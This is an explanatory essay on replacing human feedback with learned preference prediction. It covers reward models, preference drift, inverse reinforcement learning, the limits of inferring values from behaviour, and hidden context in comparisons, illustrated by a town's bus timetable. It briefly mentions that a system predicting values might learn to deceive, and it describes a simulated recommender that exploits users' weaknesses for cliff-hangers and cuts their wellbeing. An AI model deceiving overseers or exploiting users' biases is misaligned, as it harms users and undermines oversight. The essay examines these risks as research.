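# Predicting Human Preferences, and How They Will Change, Instead of Asking

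## What it would mean to predict preferences instead of asking

An AI system that acts on people's behalf needs to know what those people want. Developers mostly find out by asking. They show people pairs of outputs, record which one each person prefers, train the system on the answers, and collect more when the old answers no longer fit. The alternative is to train a function that predicts what different people want, now and later, well enough for the system to act on the prediction and rarely ask anybody. Researchers have proposed parts of this for about a decade, and they still disagree about whether developers could ever stop asking.

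Much of that disagreement appears in one 2024 comment thread on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had posted about combining human and AI judgement to supervise AI systems, and they had to explain why humans should stay involved at all. In their own experiments, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI fact-checker rated 87.7% of 1,918 AI-written sentences correctly, while individual human raters averaged 75.1%. A majority vote of people beat the AI by 71.3% to 60.5% on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, but the AI was more accurate over the whole set.

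They wanted to keep people involved partly because human values keep evolving. They added that humans are "definitionally more accurate" than any machine about what humans want. An AI might get good at predicting the right behaviour in unfamiliar cases, but they thought it was unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

A commenter, Charlie Steiner, disagreed. Steiner wrote that people's answers don't directly reveal some underlying truth, because they shift with context and people sometimes reject their own answers when asked to reflect on them. Steiner added that AI will eventually be able to predict how humans behave in new contexts, so no safety plan should depend on AI being unable to do this. Bridgers, answering for the team, agreed that humans can be wrong about what their values imply. The team's claim was only that a human value has to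 be one that humans actually hold, which makes humans the source of information about it. Steiner accepted that and then made the central argument on this subject. A committee of humans reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so its behavior can be predicted. An AI that is good at such predictions can work out the committee's verdict beforehand and treat it as feedback, which makes the meeting unnecessary if the prediction is accurate.

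Bridgers asked in response how anyone would know that the prediction was accurate. Checking would require some human input. The team agreed that if the prediction proved accurate, further input could be more limited, but they expected some checking to continue because values change and systems drift.

The two positions are closer than they look, because people can be the source of information about their values and still have their answers predicted. But Steiner's conclusion depends on the condition "if the prediction is accurate", and accuracy is harder to establish here than in fact-checking. The DeepMind team could score their fact-checker against reference labels prepared by careful raters, whereas a preference predictor has to be checked against the same people it is supposed to replace. Also, if a committee's verdict depends on what its members happened to read beforehand, somebody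 still has to choose which version of the meeting to predict, which is awkward for Steiner's position.

### A town and its buses

Suppose a town hands its bus timetable to an AI system for ten years. At the start, the town surveys 1,000 residents, showing them pairs of possible timetables and asking which they prefer. The budget covers a fixed number of bus hours, so any gain for one group means a loss for another. The sharpest choice is between a last bus at eleven at night and extra buses in the middle of the day. The ticket machines keep counting passengers, but the town runs no second survey. Each year the system sets a new timetable for the current residents, some of whom will have aged, changed jobs or moved in since the survey.

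This system needs a preference function, a learned rule that takes an outcome and returns a score for how much somebody wants it. For the town, the rule also needs the person and the date as inputs, so r(x, i, t) is the score that person i gives timetable x at time t. Without i, the function would describe an average resident who may not exist. The date matters because preferences change, and a function without t would describe the town only as it was in the year of the survey. A nurse on late shifts, for example, may score the eleven o'clock bus highly this year and not care about it after moving to days.

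The evidence for such a function comes in two forms. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, like the survey answers. A revealed preference is what a person's choices are taken to show, like a ticket bought for the 8.15. Neither is the preference itself. A resident may vote for the late bus and never ride it, perhaps because they find it comforting to know the bus is there or because voting for it seemed public-spirited. Ticket sales cannot show demand for a bus that does not run. Spizzirri (2025) points out in *The Specification Trap* that a person who picks option A over option B might be acting from deep conviction, a passing whim, conformity, a misunderstanding, or a wish to steer the AI's future behaviour, and the recorded choice is identical in every case. Economists discussed this problem long before AI researchers did. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training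 language models, Lambert cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choice and preference are different things. The next section covers how far preferences can still be inferred from behaviour.

### From comparisons to scores

The standard tool for turning comparisons into scores is the reward model, a preference function that developers train on people's choices and then use to train or steer an AI. Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score and makes the probability of choosing one option over another depend on the gap between their scores:

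P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = score of A − score of B

Suppose the late-bus timetable scores 1.2 and the midday timetable 0.4. The gap is 0.8 and e^−0.8 is about 0.45, so the model predicts that a respondent picks the late bus with probability 1/1.45, or about 69% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same answer. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences matter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The formula gives 50% when the scores are equal, and the higher-scoring option becomes nearly certain to be chosen as the gap widens. This fits the common observation that people waver most between options they like about equally.

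Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from recorded choices. The developer starts with arbitrary scores and assigns each choice a penalty. If a respondent chose the late bus, the penalty is −ln(0.69), about 0.37; if the respondent chose the midday service, it is −ln(0.31), about 1.17. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average penalty. In a language model, a neural network computes the scores from the text, so the fitted model can also score texts that nobody compared. The town's system would, in the same way, score timetables that were not in the survey.

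The 69% could mean that 690 of the 1,000 respondents firmly want the late bus and 310 firmly do not, or that all 1,000 are undecided and lean slightly towards it. The basic formula produces the same two scores in both cases, although the first town has a losing minority with a real grievance and the second hardly has one.

The formula also doesn't account for time. Suppose that by the tenth year only 45% of residents would choose the late bus. The true gap is then ln(0.45/0.55), about −0.2. The fitted gap is still 0.8, so the system keeps running the late bus even though most residents would now prefer the midday service. The model still accurately describes the survey results, which are now out of date.

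*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) measured this ageing by fitting models to participants' answers up to a certain point and then tracking the error over successive batches of ten later questions. For participants whose preferences had changed, the error grew with time in three of four settings. Lambert complains more generally that preferences drift both during and after labelling, which is a problem for anyone who collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly.

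### Static and dynamic alignment

An AI can be aligned with what people wanted when its developers trained it, or with what people want when it acts. The essay *static vs dynamic alignment*, written at the Oxford Future Impact Group, calls the first static alignment and the second dynamic alignment. It gives the example of a customer who asks for "the plant with the most flowers on the table". The customer may mean one particular plant that happens to fit the description, or whichever plant fits it. In the second case, if someone adds a plant with twice as many flowers, the customer should get that one instead. A statically aligned AI treats "what humans want" as referring to something fixed, like the particular plant, while a dynamically aligned AI treats it as a description of whatever currently fits.

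The essay's other example is Pax, a robot babysitter whose employers ask it to stop the children's arguments. Later the parents decide that constructive arguments are good for children. Static Pax keeps breaking arguments up, while dynamic Pax, whose underlying goal is to do whatever the parents want concerning childcare, lets the constructive ones continue. The essay argues that dynamic alignment is better in most situations, but that static alignment is more likely to come out of training because a fixed target is easier to train towards and requires less awareness of the surroundings. The two versions behave identically until the parents change their minds, so to tell them apart earlier, a tester would have to give Pax convincing false evidence that this had happened.

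Over long periods the difference gets large. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the founding event of AI research, had built an AI aligned to the values of its time, and that it was used as widely as language models are today. People now would find that system repressive, and its continued use would hold them to a moral consensus they no longer share. Freedman proposes asking new participants a small set of the original questions once values have shifted, and refitting only the part of the model that distinguishes one person from another, which takes far less work than starting over. Freedman distinguishes updating the model after values change from predicting where they are heading, and calls updating the simpler problem.

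Waiting has a cost, and Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put a formula to it. In their mathematical model, each person has an AI assistant that keeps an estimate of the person's values. At every step the assistant closes a fixed fraction of the distance between its estimate and the person's actual values; that fraction is the learning rate. If the values move steadily, the estimate trails behind, and the gap settles where the distance closed per step equals the distance moved:

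gap = speed of drift / learning rate

With the default settings, a drift of 0.002 per step and a learning rate of 0.1, the gap settles at 0.02. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 raises the gap to 0.2. With a learning rate of zero, which is the snapshot, the gap keeps growing for as long as the drift lasts. These figures come from equations, and nobody has measured such speeds in real people, but the reasoning holds for any estimate that closes a fixed fraction of the gap to its target at each step.

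A forecast is an attempt to close the gap between residents' survey answers and their later views without surveying them again. If the town's system had the right direction and speed of opinion change, it could estimate residents' views in year ten instead of relying on their views at the time of the survey. If it had the right speed but the wrong direction, its estimate would be twice as far off as the original survey result.

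The predicting system has a dynamic aim, to serve what people want at time t, but its information is static because it stopped asking in year one. Spizzirri argues that a specification of human values becomes a trap when it "ceases to update from the process it governs". A forecast that nobody corrects fits this description, even though its output changes every year. Spizzirri's worry is partly that new circumstances change what the questions mean, so a correct extrapolation of the old answers can still miss what people want. If shared driverless vans reach the town in year six, no trend in the survey covers them, because the survey offered only buses. Spizzirri does accept closed specifications for bounded tools under outside monitoring, and a bus timetable is probably such a case if somebody really is monitoring it.

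### Which human input would go

"Without asking people" can mean several things, because people contribute to these systems in at least four ways. They supply the initial training data. They continually give routine answers that keep a model current. They take part in audits, which occasionally check the predictions against what real people say or do. They may also have the power to correct or veto the system's decisions.

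Predicting preferences still requires initial data from people, since a function that has learned nothing from them can't be expected to predict what they prefer. Jain and colleagues observe that even if AI raters judged all AI outputs, developers might still use human input to train those raters and human judgements to evaluate them, and somebody would have to write the rules that the AI follows.

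The proposal tries to remove continual feedback. The town surveys residents once instead of every year. Some feedback remains, because a system that tracks ticket counts is still learning from residents, even though it doesn't ask them questions. Whether that is enough depends on how much the system can learn about their preferences from their behaviour.

Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes an early design by Paul Christiano for reducing audits. Each time the system needs human feedback, it consults a real person with a very small probability, perhaps 0.001%. Whether or not it consults anyone, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say if consulted. The rare real consultations give the predictor something definite to predict. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for the project, under the name "Counterfactual Human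 Oversight". Christiano argues against letting the probability fall to zero, because overseers who are never consulted forget how to oversee and because the predictor needs some contact with the people it predicts. The suggested rate suits machines that make millions of small decisions. A town that sets ten timetables in ten years would have about one chance in ten thousand of ever consulting anyone, so a system that makes a few large decisions needs a different rule for its audits. A separate section covers how often people must still be asked.

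A veto is a power as well as a source of information, so even an accurate prediction can't replace it, just as an accurate poll can't replace counting the votes. Steiner argued that human control in the physical world is more exposed to manipulation than control built into the logic of the AI's decisions, because a predicted committee cannot be flattered or misled. Bridgers answered that handing over all control is risky too, since a system that predicts human values perfectly might still learn to deceive. Steiner's point about manipulation is fair, but a predicted veto fails when the prediction fails, which is exactly when a veto is needed.

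Predicting preferences doesn't require giving up the veto. The town council can keep the right to reject a timetable, and each rejection gives the system information it had not predicted. But a lack of rejections doesn't confirm the predictions, because residents complain about a bus that was cancelled last month but seldom about the absence of one they would have liked after six years of slowly changing habits.

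## Inferring what people want from what they do

The town surveys its residents once, but its ticket machines record journeys for ten years. If the system could work out from the tickets what residents want, one survey might be enough. Researchers use the term inverse reinforcement learning for inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from how it acts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the computer searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it.

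### From choices back to values

The developer first describes the situations people can be in, the actions open to them, and where each action leads. The developer then lists candidate reward functions, each a guess about what a person wants, and chooses a behavioural model, a rule for how somebody with a given reward function would act. The computer calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be under each candidate, and raises the probability of the candidates that make that behaviour likely.

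A behavioural model in which people always choose the best option would fail quickly, because a single mistaken boarding would rule out the correct candidate. Most researchers therefore assume noisy rationality: people usually pick the better option, and they slip more often when the options are close in value. As a formula,

P(option) = exp(β × value of that option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all options

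The number β describes how reliably a person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person becomes almost certain to pick the best option. With two options and β = 1, the formula is Bradley–Terry again. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the general formula by assuming that people's choices are on average within some fixed distance of the best, and are otherwise as unpredictable as possible.

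Suppose two buses run to the station, one leaving at 8.05 and one at 8.15, and 70% of riders take the earlier one. Dividing the formula for the earlier bus by the formula for the later one gives exp(β × difference in value) = 0.7/0.3, so β times the difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The town can learn only this product from the tickets. To get the difference itself, it has to divide by β, which nobody has observed.

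| Assumed β | Value of the earlier bus minus the later | What riders want, on this assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | The earlier bus |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | The earlier bus, twice as strongly, though they choose less carefully |
| −1 | −0.85 | The later bus, though they tend to board the wrong one |

A misprinted sign could produce a negative β. Suppose the 8.15 is an express that reaches the station first, but the sign at the stop swaps the two buses' arrival times. Riders in a hurry would then board the 8.05, and the ticket machines would record them choosing the bus they least want.

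Whether β is set to 1 or 0.5, the system infers that people prefer the earlier bus. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, confirm that under noisy rationality a wrong β doesn't change how the inferred rewards rank possible courses of action, as long as it is positive. But β matters when a town has to weigh one group's preferences against another's. If commuters choose with β = 1 and shoppers with β = 0.5, the same 70% share in each group means that the shoppers care twice as much. A system that assumes β = 1 for everybody would count the shoppers' preference at half its strength.

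The same arithmetic applies to one rider. Suppose the system initially assigns equal probability to the rider valuing the earlier bus 0.85 more than the later one and 0.85 less. With β = 1, one boarding of the earlier bus, the 8.05, raises the probability that the rider prefers it to 70%, and a second raises it to about 84%. With β = −1, the same two boardings lower that probability to about 16%.

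Real behaviour mostly comes in sequences of actions, which adds further unknowns. A resident who walks past the nearest stop to one further away may be heading for the express, and probably isn't walking further for enjoyment. To infer that the express is the reason for the walk, the system needs information about where each action leads and how heavily the resident discounts later benefits.

### Why any preference fits any behaviour

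The misprinted sign is one case of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair. One half is a reward function, which represents what the person wants. The other is a planner, the process that turns what the person wants into what the person does, including biases and errors. Behaviour is the planner applied to the reward:

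planner(reward) = behaviour

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, not their reward function or the planner that turns it into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because one can always choose a planner that outputs the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. A resident who catches the 8.05 bus every weekday might want to get to work, to lose the job, or to collect bus tickets, and for each of these goals some planner produces the same behaviour. The ambiguity matters because whatever a system does without knowing the reward, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

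Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Since running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, no such program can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd accounts of the bus rider come close to that minimum:

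- The rider wants nothing, and the planner is simply a record of what the rider does in each situation.
- The rider wants, at every moment, exactly the action the rider takes, and the planner picks whatever scores highest right now. On this account nobody ever makes a mistake.
- The rider hates every action the rider takes, and the planner picks whatever scores lowest.

Each of these needs a description of the behaviour plus a few lines of code. A believable account must also specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. In one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers changed their offers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need such details for every bias. People also disagree, both across cultures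 and within them, about what counts as a bias, so it can't be determined from behaviour alone. The simplest explanations are therefore likely to be the absurd ones.

This last step is the least secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. Perhaps people do have something like goals in their heads, and the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour computes those goals and acts on them. The believable account would then be about as short as the absurd ones. But we still couldn't pick it out by its simplicity, because adding two minus signs to any believable pair gives another of almost the same length, in which the person wants the exact opposite and the planner reverses it.

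Another objection is that the same argument would rule out inferences that work in physics. Physicists also explain what they observe by two things they don't observe directly, the laws of nature and the starting conditions, and favoring simple explanations has served them well. But dividing the two wrongly does little harm in physics if every prediction is still right. A timetable system that wrongly separates residents' wants from their errors may predict every boarding and still run the buses they least want.

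Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict perfectly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. Predicting what people do is therefore not the same as knowing what they want. This limits Steiner's argument, from the previous section, that an AI could replace a committee's meeting by predicting its verdict. The verdict is also behaviour, so an exact prediction would reproduce the committee's haste and misunderstandings along with its values.

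Survey answers are behaviour too, so the theorem applies to asking people as well as to watching them. The advantage of asking is that almost everyone accepts the assumption it needs, that people mostly mean what they say.

### Assumptions about how people err

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers must add what they call normative assumptions, which are claims about what people want, or about what counts as a mistake, that cannot be learned from observation alone. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree, which suggests that they share many of them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example of somebody who is red in the face and shouting insults. Most people would conclude that this person is angry and that the anger is bad, without noticing that they had assumed anything.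 Other assumptions settle conflicts, for instance by ranking moral values above matters of taste. In the town example, one assumption might be that a person running after a bus wants to catch it.

Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list of assumptions would be far too long to write by hand. They expect programmers to try some, see what the AI does, and revise. They also warn that learning people's biases is itself risky, and illustrate this with a simulated video recommender. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos, with the goal of getting a user to watch to the end. Half of each video's features relate to what the user enjoys and half to tricks such as cliff-hangers, and both affect whether the user finishes.

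In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, a recommender given a user's tastes and weaknesses got about 77% of its videos watched in full, while one that always picked the video the user would value most got about 46%. Users of the first scored about −2.4 and users of the second about +3, on a scale where zero means doing something else. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI should learn values directly instead of learning biases and deducing values from behaviour. The simulation supports a narrower conclusion, because the harm depends on the recommender's goal as well as its information. A recommender that aimed at the user's enjoyment could use the same information about a weakness for cliff-hangers to discount the views they produce.

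Many researchers have taken the deduction route anyway, because psychologists have documented many biases that a developer could write into the planner. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how much this helps. They used simulated people, since nobody knows a real person's true reward function or can assign that person a bias. The simulated people had biases such as being too optimistic, overestimating their control over events, and looking only a few steps ahead. The computer then estimated each one's reward function from their behaviour.

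When the computer had the right model of the bias, biased people's preferences were often easier to infer than those of perfectly rational people. In one test, an observer watched a simulated driver merge into traffic and tried to infer which of four candidate reward functions the driver had. The observer was penalized for assigning probability to the wrong candidates, and one who learned nothing would have an average penalty of ln 4, about 1.386. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead left the penalty at 1.383, because that driver merged in much the same way whatever the reward was. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake only if speed mattered enough. Watching that driver cut the penalty to 0.690, roughly what remains when the observer has narrowed four candidates to two.

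When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as merely noisy, the inferred rewards could be worse than if the computer had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Suppose bus riders look only at the next departure and board a slow 8.05, although the 8.15 overtakes it. A system that assumes noisy rationality would infer that they like the slow bus and might schedule more slow buses.

Chan and colleagues found that the model needn't be exact. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still gave much better results than assuming noise. A proof by Skalse and Abate appears to contradict this. It shows that, for a wide class of behavioural models, including noisy rationality, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount rate can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. So can a small error about where actions lead or in the observed behaviour.

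A simplified example shows how a small error about how someone discounts the future can greatly distort an estimate of what they want. Suppose a resident values next month's benefits at 90% of this month's. A loss of 90 this month and a gain of 100 next month then cancel out, since −90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0. The resident's reward function could contain that pair without any effect on behaviour. An observer who puts the figure at 91% would value the pair at +1. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, they would still have no effect on behaviour, but the observer would value the pair at +1,000, which may outweigh everything else.

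The two findings are compatible. Skalse and Abate's theorems concern the worst case among all possible reward functions, including ones with huge hidden pairs like this. Chan and colleagues gave their computer a short list of plausible candidates, at most 64 in their random test worlds, which probably kept such cases out. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the candidates, but note that the true reward function has to be on the list. So if a town is confident about the kinds of things bus riders want, it can tolerate a rough model of their biases, but otherwise it can't count on a rough model being good enough.

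People often discount the near future steeply and the distant future gently, a common bias called hyperbolic discounting. For example, a resident plans on Sunday to catch the early bus to the swimming pool, then stays in bed on Monday morning. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that the behaviour of such people generally contains too little information about their reward function to identify the best course of action for them, because several reward functions can produce the same behaviour but imply different best actions. The town would have to ask the resident about the swimming, or decide for itself whether the Sunday plan or the Monday lie-in reflects what the resident wants.

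### Corrections, surroundings and clicks

Jeon and colleagues showed that many kinds of evidence besides ticket sales fit the noisy-rationality formula. To apply the formula, the developer specifies the set of options the person chose from, even if nobody listed them at the time, and maps each option to outcomes that the reward function can score.

Switching off a robot is a clear example of an action that reveals a preference. The person could have pressed the button or done nothing. Doing nothing would have let the robot finish what it was doing, while pressing the button made it stop partway and stay still. So the robot can treat the button press as a choice of the second outcome over the first, and infer that its plan had a low value. A council's veto of a timetable works the same way, and so do physical corrections. Somebody who pushes a robot's arm away from a cup has chosen one push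 among all possible pushes, and the developer works out what path each push would have produced.

The weakness of this method is that the developer has to guess which options people had. Buying a ticket for the 8.05 bus is evidence only that the rider preferred it to the alternatives they knew of and could afford. If the system assumes that everyone could have taken a taxi, it will infer that people who had no other way to travel strongly prefer the bus. Skalse and Abate mention earlier work in which assuming the wrong set of options sometimes led to catastrophic errors.

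People also leave evidence of what they want in their surroundings. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the observation that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is still intact after Alice has been moving around the room for some time, which would be less likely if she didn't care about it, so the robot goes around it. The algorithm considers the pasts that could have led to the present state under each candidate reward function, and favours the candidates that make the present state likely.

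In small simulated worlds, this worked for more than avoiding damage. The algorithm inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked, and the robot picked them. But some inferences were odd. In a world with a running toy train and one missing battery, the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and also that she disliked batteries, because the evidence fitted both. It also let the robot break a vase far from Alice's route, because she wouldn't have broken it whether or not she cared about it. The robot spared this vase when Alice's starting point was unknown, because the algorithm then considered pasts in which she would have walked into it.

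The method needs a lot of background knowledge. Shah and colleagues gave the algorithm the rules of each world, a list of the features that might matter, and an estimate of how long Alice had been there. The estimate matters because picking two apples in a few minutes suggests that she was interested in them, while picking two in a year suggests that she hardly wanted any. The method also misses anything that people value but didn't bring about, such as oxygen in the air.

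In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced much of the hand-written knowledge with neural networks that work backwards from the present to reconstruct past actions. Their algorithm reproduced a specific skill in a simulated robot from a single snapshot. But the snapshot came from a performer doing the skill optimally, so the experiment did not involve human error.

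A town has plenty of physical evidence of what people want, such as a path they have worn across the grass to a bus stop. But this evidence is of little use for tracking how their preferences change, because the path took years to form and may outlast the commuters who made it.

Clicks and viewing time are the largest source of behavioural data, and companies already use them to decide what to show people. But even a company that cares only about making its users happy can misread this data. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more chips, or may hope the host will take the bowl away.

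Their mathematical model divides the user into an impulsive self, which moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a reflective self, which decides the rest of the time. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Each item triggers the impulse to continue with probability p. An item is worth v to the reflective self while it is still interested, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth W. If the user visits at all, then on average

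session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.5 and p = 0, the user views two items and gains 2. If the company finds content that holds the user's real interest for longer, raising q to 0.75, the session doubles to four items and the gain doubles to 4. If it instead finds content that is only harder to put down, raising p to 2/3 while q stays at 0.5, the session also doubles to four items, but the gain falls to zero. The company sees the same increase in session length in both cases. If it raises p any further, the visit is no longer worth making, and the user suddenly quits when engagement is at its highest.

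Ticket counts have the same defect. If the town replaces a direct route with two shorter ones, passengers have to change buses, so each journey counts as two boardings. The count may rise a lot while the service gets worse.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of other data could help a company distinguish the two kinds of content. They also explicitly treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Most people would probably accept it in the case of the chips, but one could make the opposite assumption about somebody whose reflective self is too strict.

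A more recent approach tries to infer a user's mental state at each click. *Beyond the Click* (2026) describes a method for labelling records of behaviour with probable mental states, which human experts then checked. On MovieLens, a film-rating dataset in which the type of action reveals nothing about the film's quality, the labels improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy by up to 6.6%. On a set of AOL search records, the labels had little room to improve predictions because clicks already predicted behaviour well. Better prediction doesn't settle which of the inferred mental states the system should serve.

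### Language models, choices and words

Language models can take over some of the work that developers used to do by hand. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes hypotheses about what food a simulated diner likes, based on the diner's path towards one restaurant or another. It then estimates how likely each step would be under each hypothesis, and the system uses the rules of probability to calculate how likely each hypothesis is. The system drew sensible conclusions about the diners. The researchers could also compare several language models with an ideal observer that calculates the exact answer, but only because they had specified how the diner plans, which nobody can do for a real person.

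With real people, the natural test is whether a model can predict their later choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports such a test with 267 adults in the United States. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 new choices themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of the new choices from the old ones, 71% from the written instructions, and 65% with no information about the person.

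Predictions based on just two well-chosen past choices were as accurate as those based on the written instructions. The problem seems to have been how the instructions were written, because accuracy rose to 73% when Claude wrote them from the same 13 choices. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom one method was better, 56% picked it, which was not significantly different from guessing.

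These gains are modest. Knowing a person's choices improved predictions by nine percentage points over knowing nothing, and a standard economic model that estimated each person's attitude to risk did as well as the language model, at 75%. Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and got similar results.

Accuracy was lower for people whose choices showed the pattern that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Such a person may prefer a sure sum to an 80% chance of a larger one, but switch to the larger sum when both probabilities are divided by four, to 25% and 20%. The switch violates standard theory because the ratio of the two probabilities hasn't changed. Participants could show up to four such patterns, and each one lowered accuracy by 2.6 points for predictions from choices and 4.1 points for predictions from instructions.

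Behaviour can't settle whether the switch is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The lottery experiment avoids the question by scoring each AI on whether it matched what the participant later chose, so an AI that copied all of a participant's errors would get full marks. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences would be less clear in settings where temptation or a wish to look good leads people to say one thing and do another.

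That matters for the proposal to combine behaviour with what people say, because a system that uses both needs a rule for when they conflict. In the lottery experiment, the predictions from choices and from instructions conflicted about a quarter of the time. When given both kinds of information in those cases, Claude's predictions followed the written instructions 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4's did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang think differences in training explain the gap. If so, the two companies have built different normative assumptions into their models, and a town that bought one of the models would also get its assumptions.

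What people say they care about may not match what a computer measures under the same name. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who had stated how much they cared about seven qualities of AI answers, such as being factual or safe, and had then rated answers from 21 language models. The researchers built a measure of each quality from the text of the answers. People who said they cared more about a quality did not give higher ratings to answers that scored well on its measure, but they did favour answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. So the stated priorities were related to the ratings, but they referred to people's impressions, which a computer can't simply measure from the text.

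Concrete requests were more useful. Longer answers raised ratings less among people who had asked for brevity, even in an earlier conversation, and more among people who had wanted longer answers. The town's survey is usefully concrete, since it shows residents pairs of actual timetables. Asking how much they value "convenience" would probably have helped the system much less in deciding whether to run the late bus.

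Chen and colleagues also tried to learn how each participant differed from the rest. The differences were real and stable, especially for length, but participants had a median of only six conversations each, too few to estimate these differences well. Adding information about individuals improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the participants as a group improved it by 1.11.

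## Modelling how preferences differ between people

Even a good model of a group can lose a lot of information if it gives each option only one score. Suppose the town is deciding whether to move some bus hours from the middle of the day to an eleven o'clock bus. The change is worth 1 to 60% of residents and −3 to the other 40%, who need the midday buses to get to the clinic. If everybody answers the survey without error, the change wins by 60 to 40. A Bradley–Terry model then scores it ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, above the present timetable. But the mean effect on residents is

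0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

The survey can't show this, because residents tick the same box whether they would lose 3 or 0.1. If the losses were 0.1, the mean effect would be +0.56 and the survey results would be identical.

### How comparisons become a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns from such data. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the model, such as who is answering. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which saves most customers a little reading but deprives poorer ones of advice they need to afford college.

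Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in such cases a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by a voting rule called Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options comes up equally often. The ranking follows because the model has one score per option, and training adjusts the scores until each option's average predicted win rate matches its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the options by how often they won.

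With two options this is a majority vote, but a third option can change the result. Suppose the survey also includes a reduced midday service, with one fewer bus than the full service. The 60% rank the late bus first, then the full midday service, then the reduced one. The 40% rank the full midday service first, then the reduced one, then the late bus.

| Timetable | Preferred to the late bus | Preferred to full midday | Preferred to reduced midday | Average |
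|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late bus | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Full midday | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Reduced midday | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The full midday service gets the highest score, although 60% of residents would choose the late bus over it. It wins only because the survey also included a reduced midday service, which scores worse against it. If the late bus's supporters all falsely claimed to prefer the reduced service to the full one, the full service's average would fall to 40% and the late bus would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people have this incentive to misreport their preferences when they know how a developer will use their answers.

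A model that ranks options by Borda count also ranks them by mean value if hidden context adds the same sort of random variation to every option. The bus change doesn't meet this condition, because it causes large losses for a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when comparisons are affected by hidden context, no method can reliably recover the ranking by mean value from them, however many it uses.

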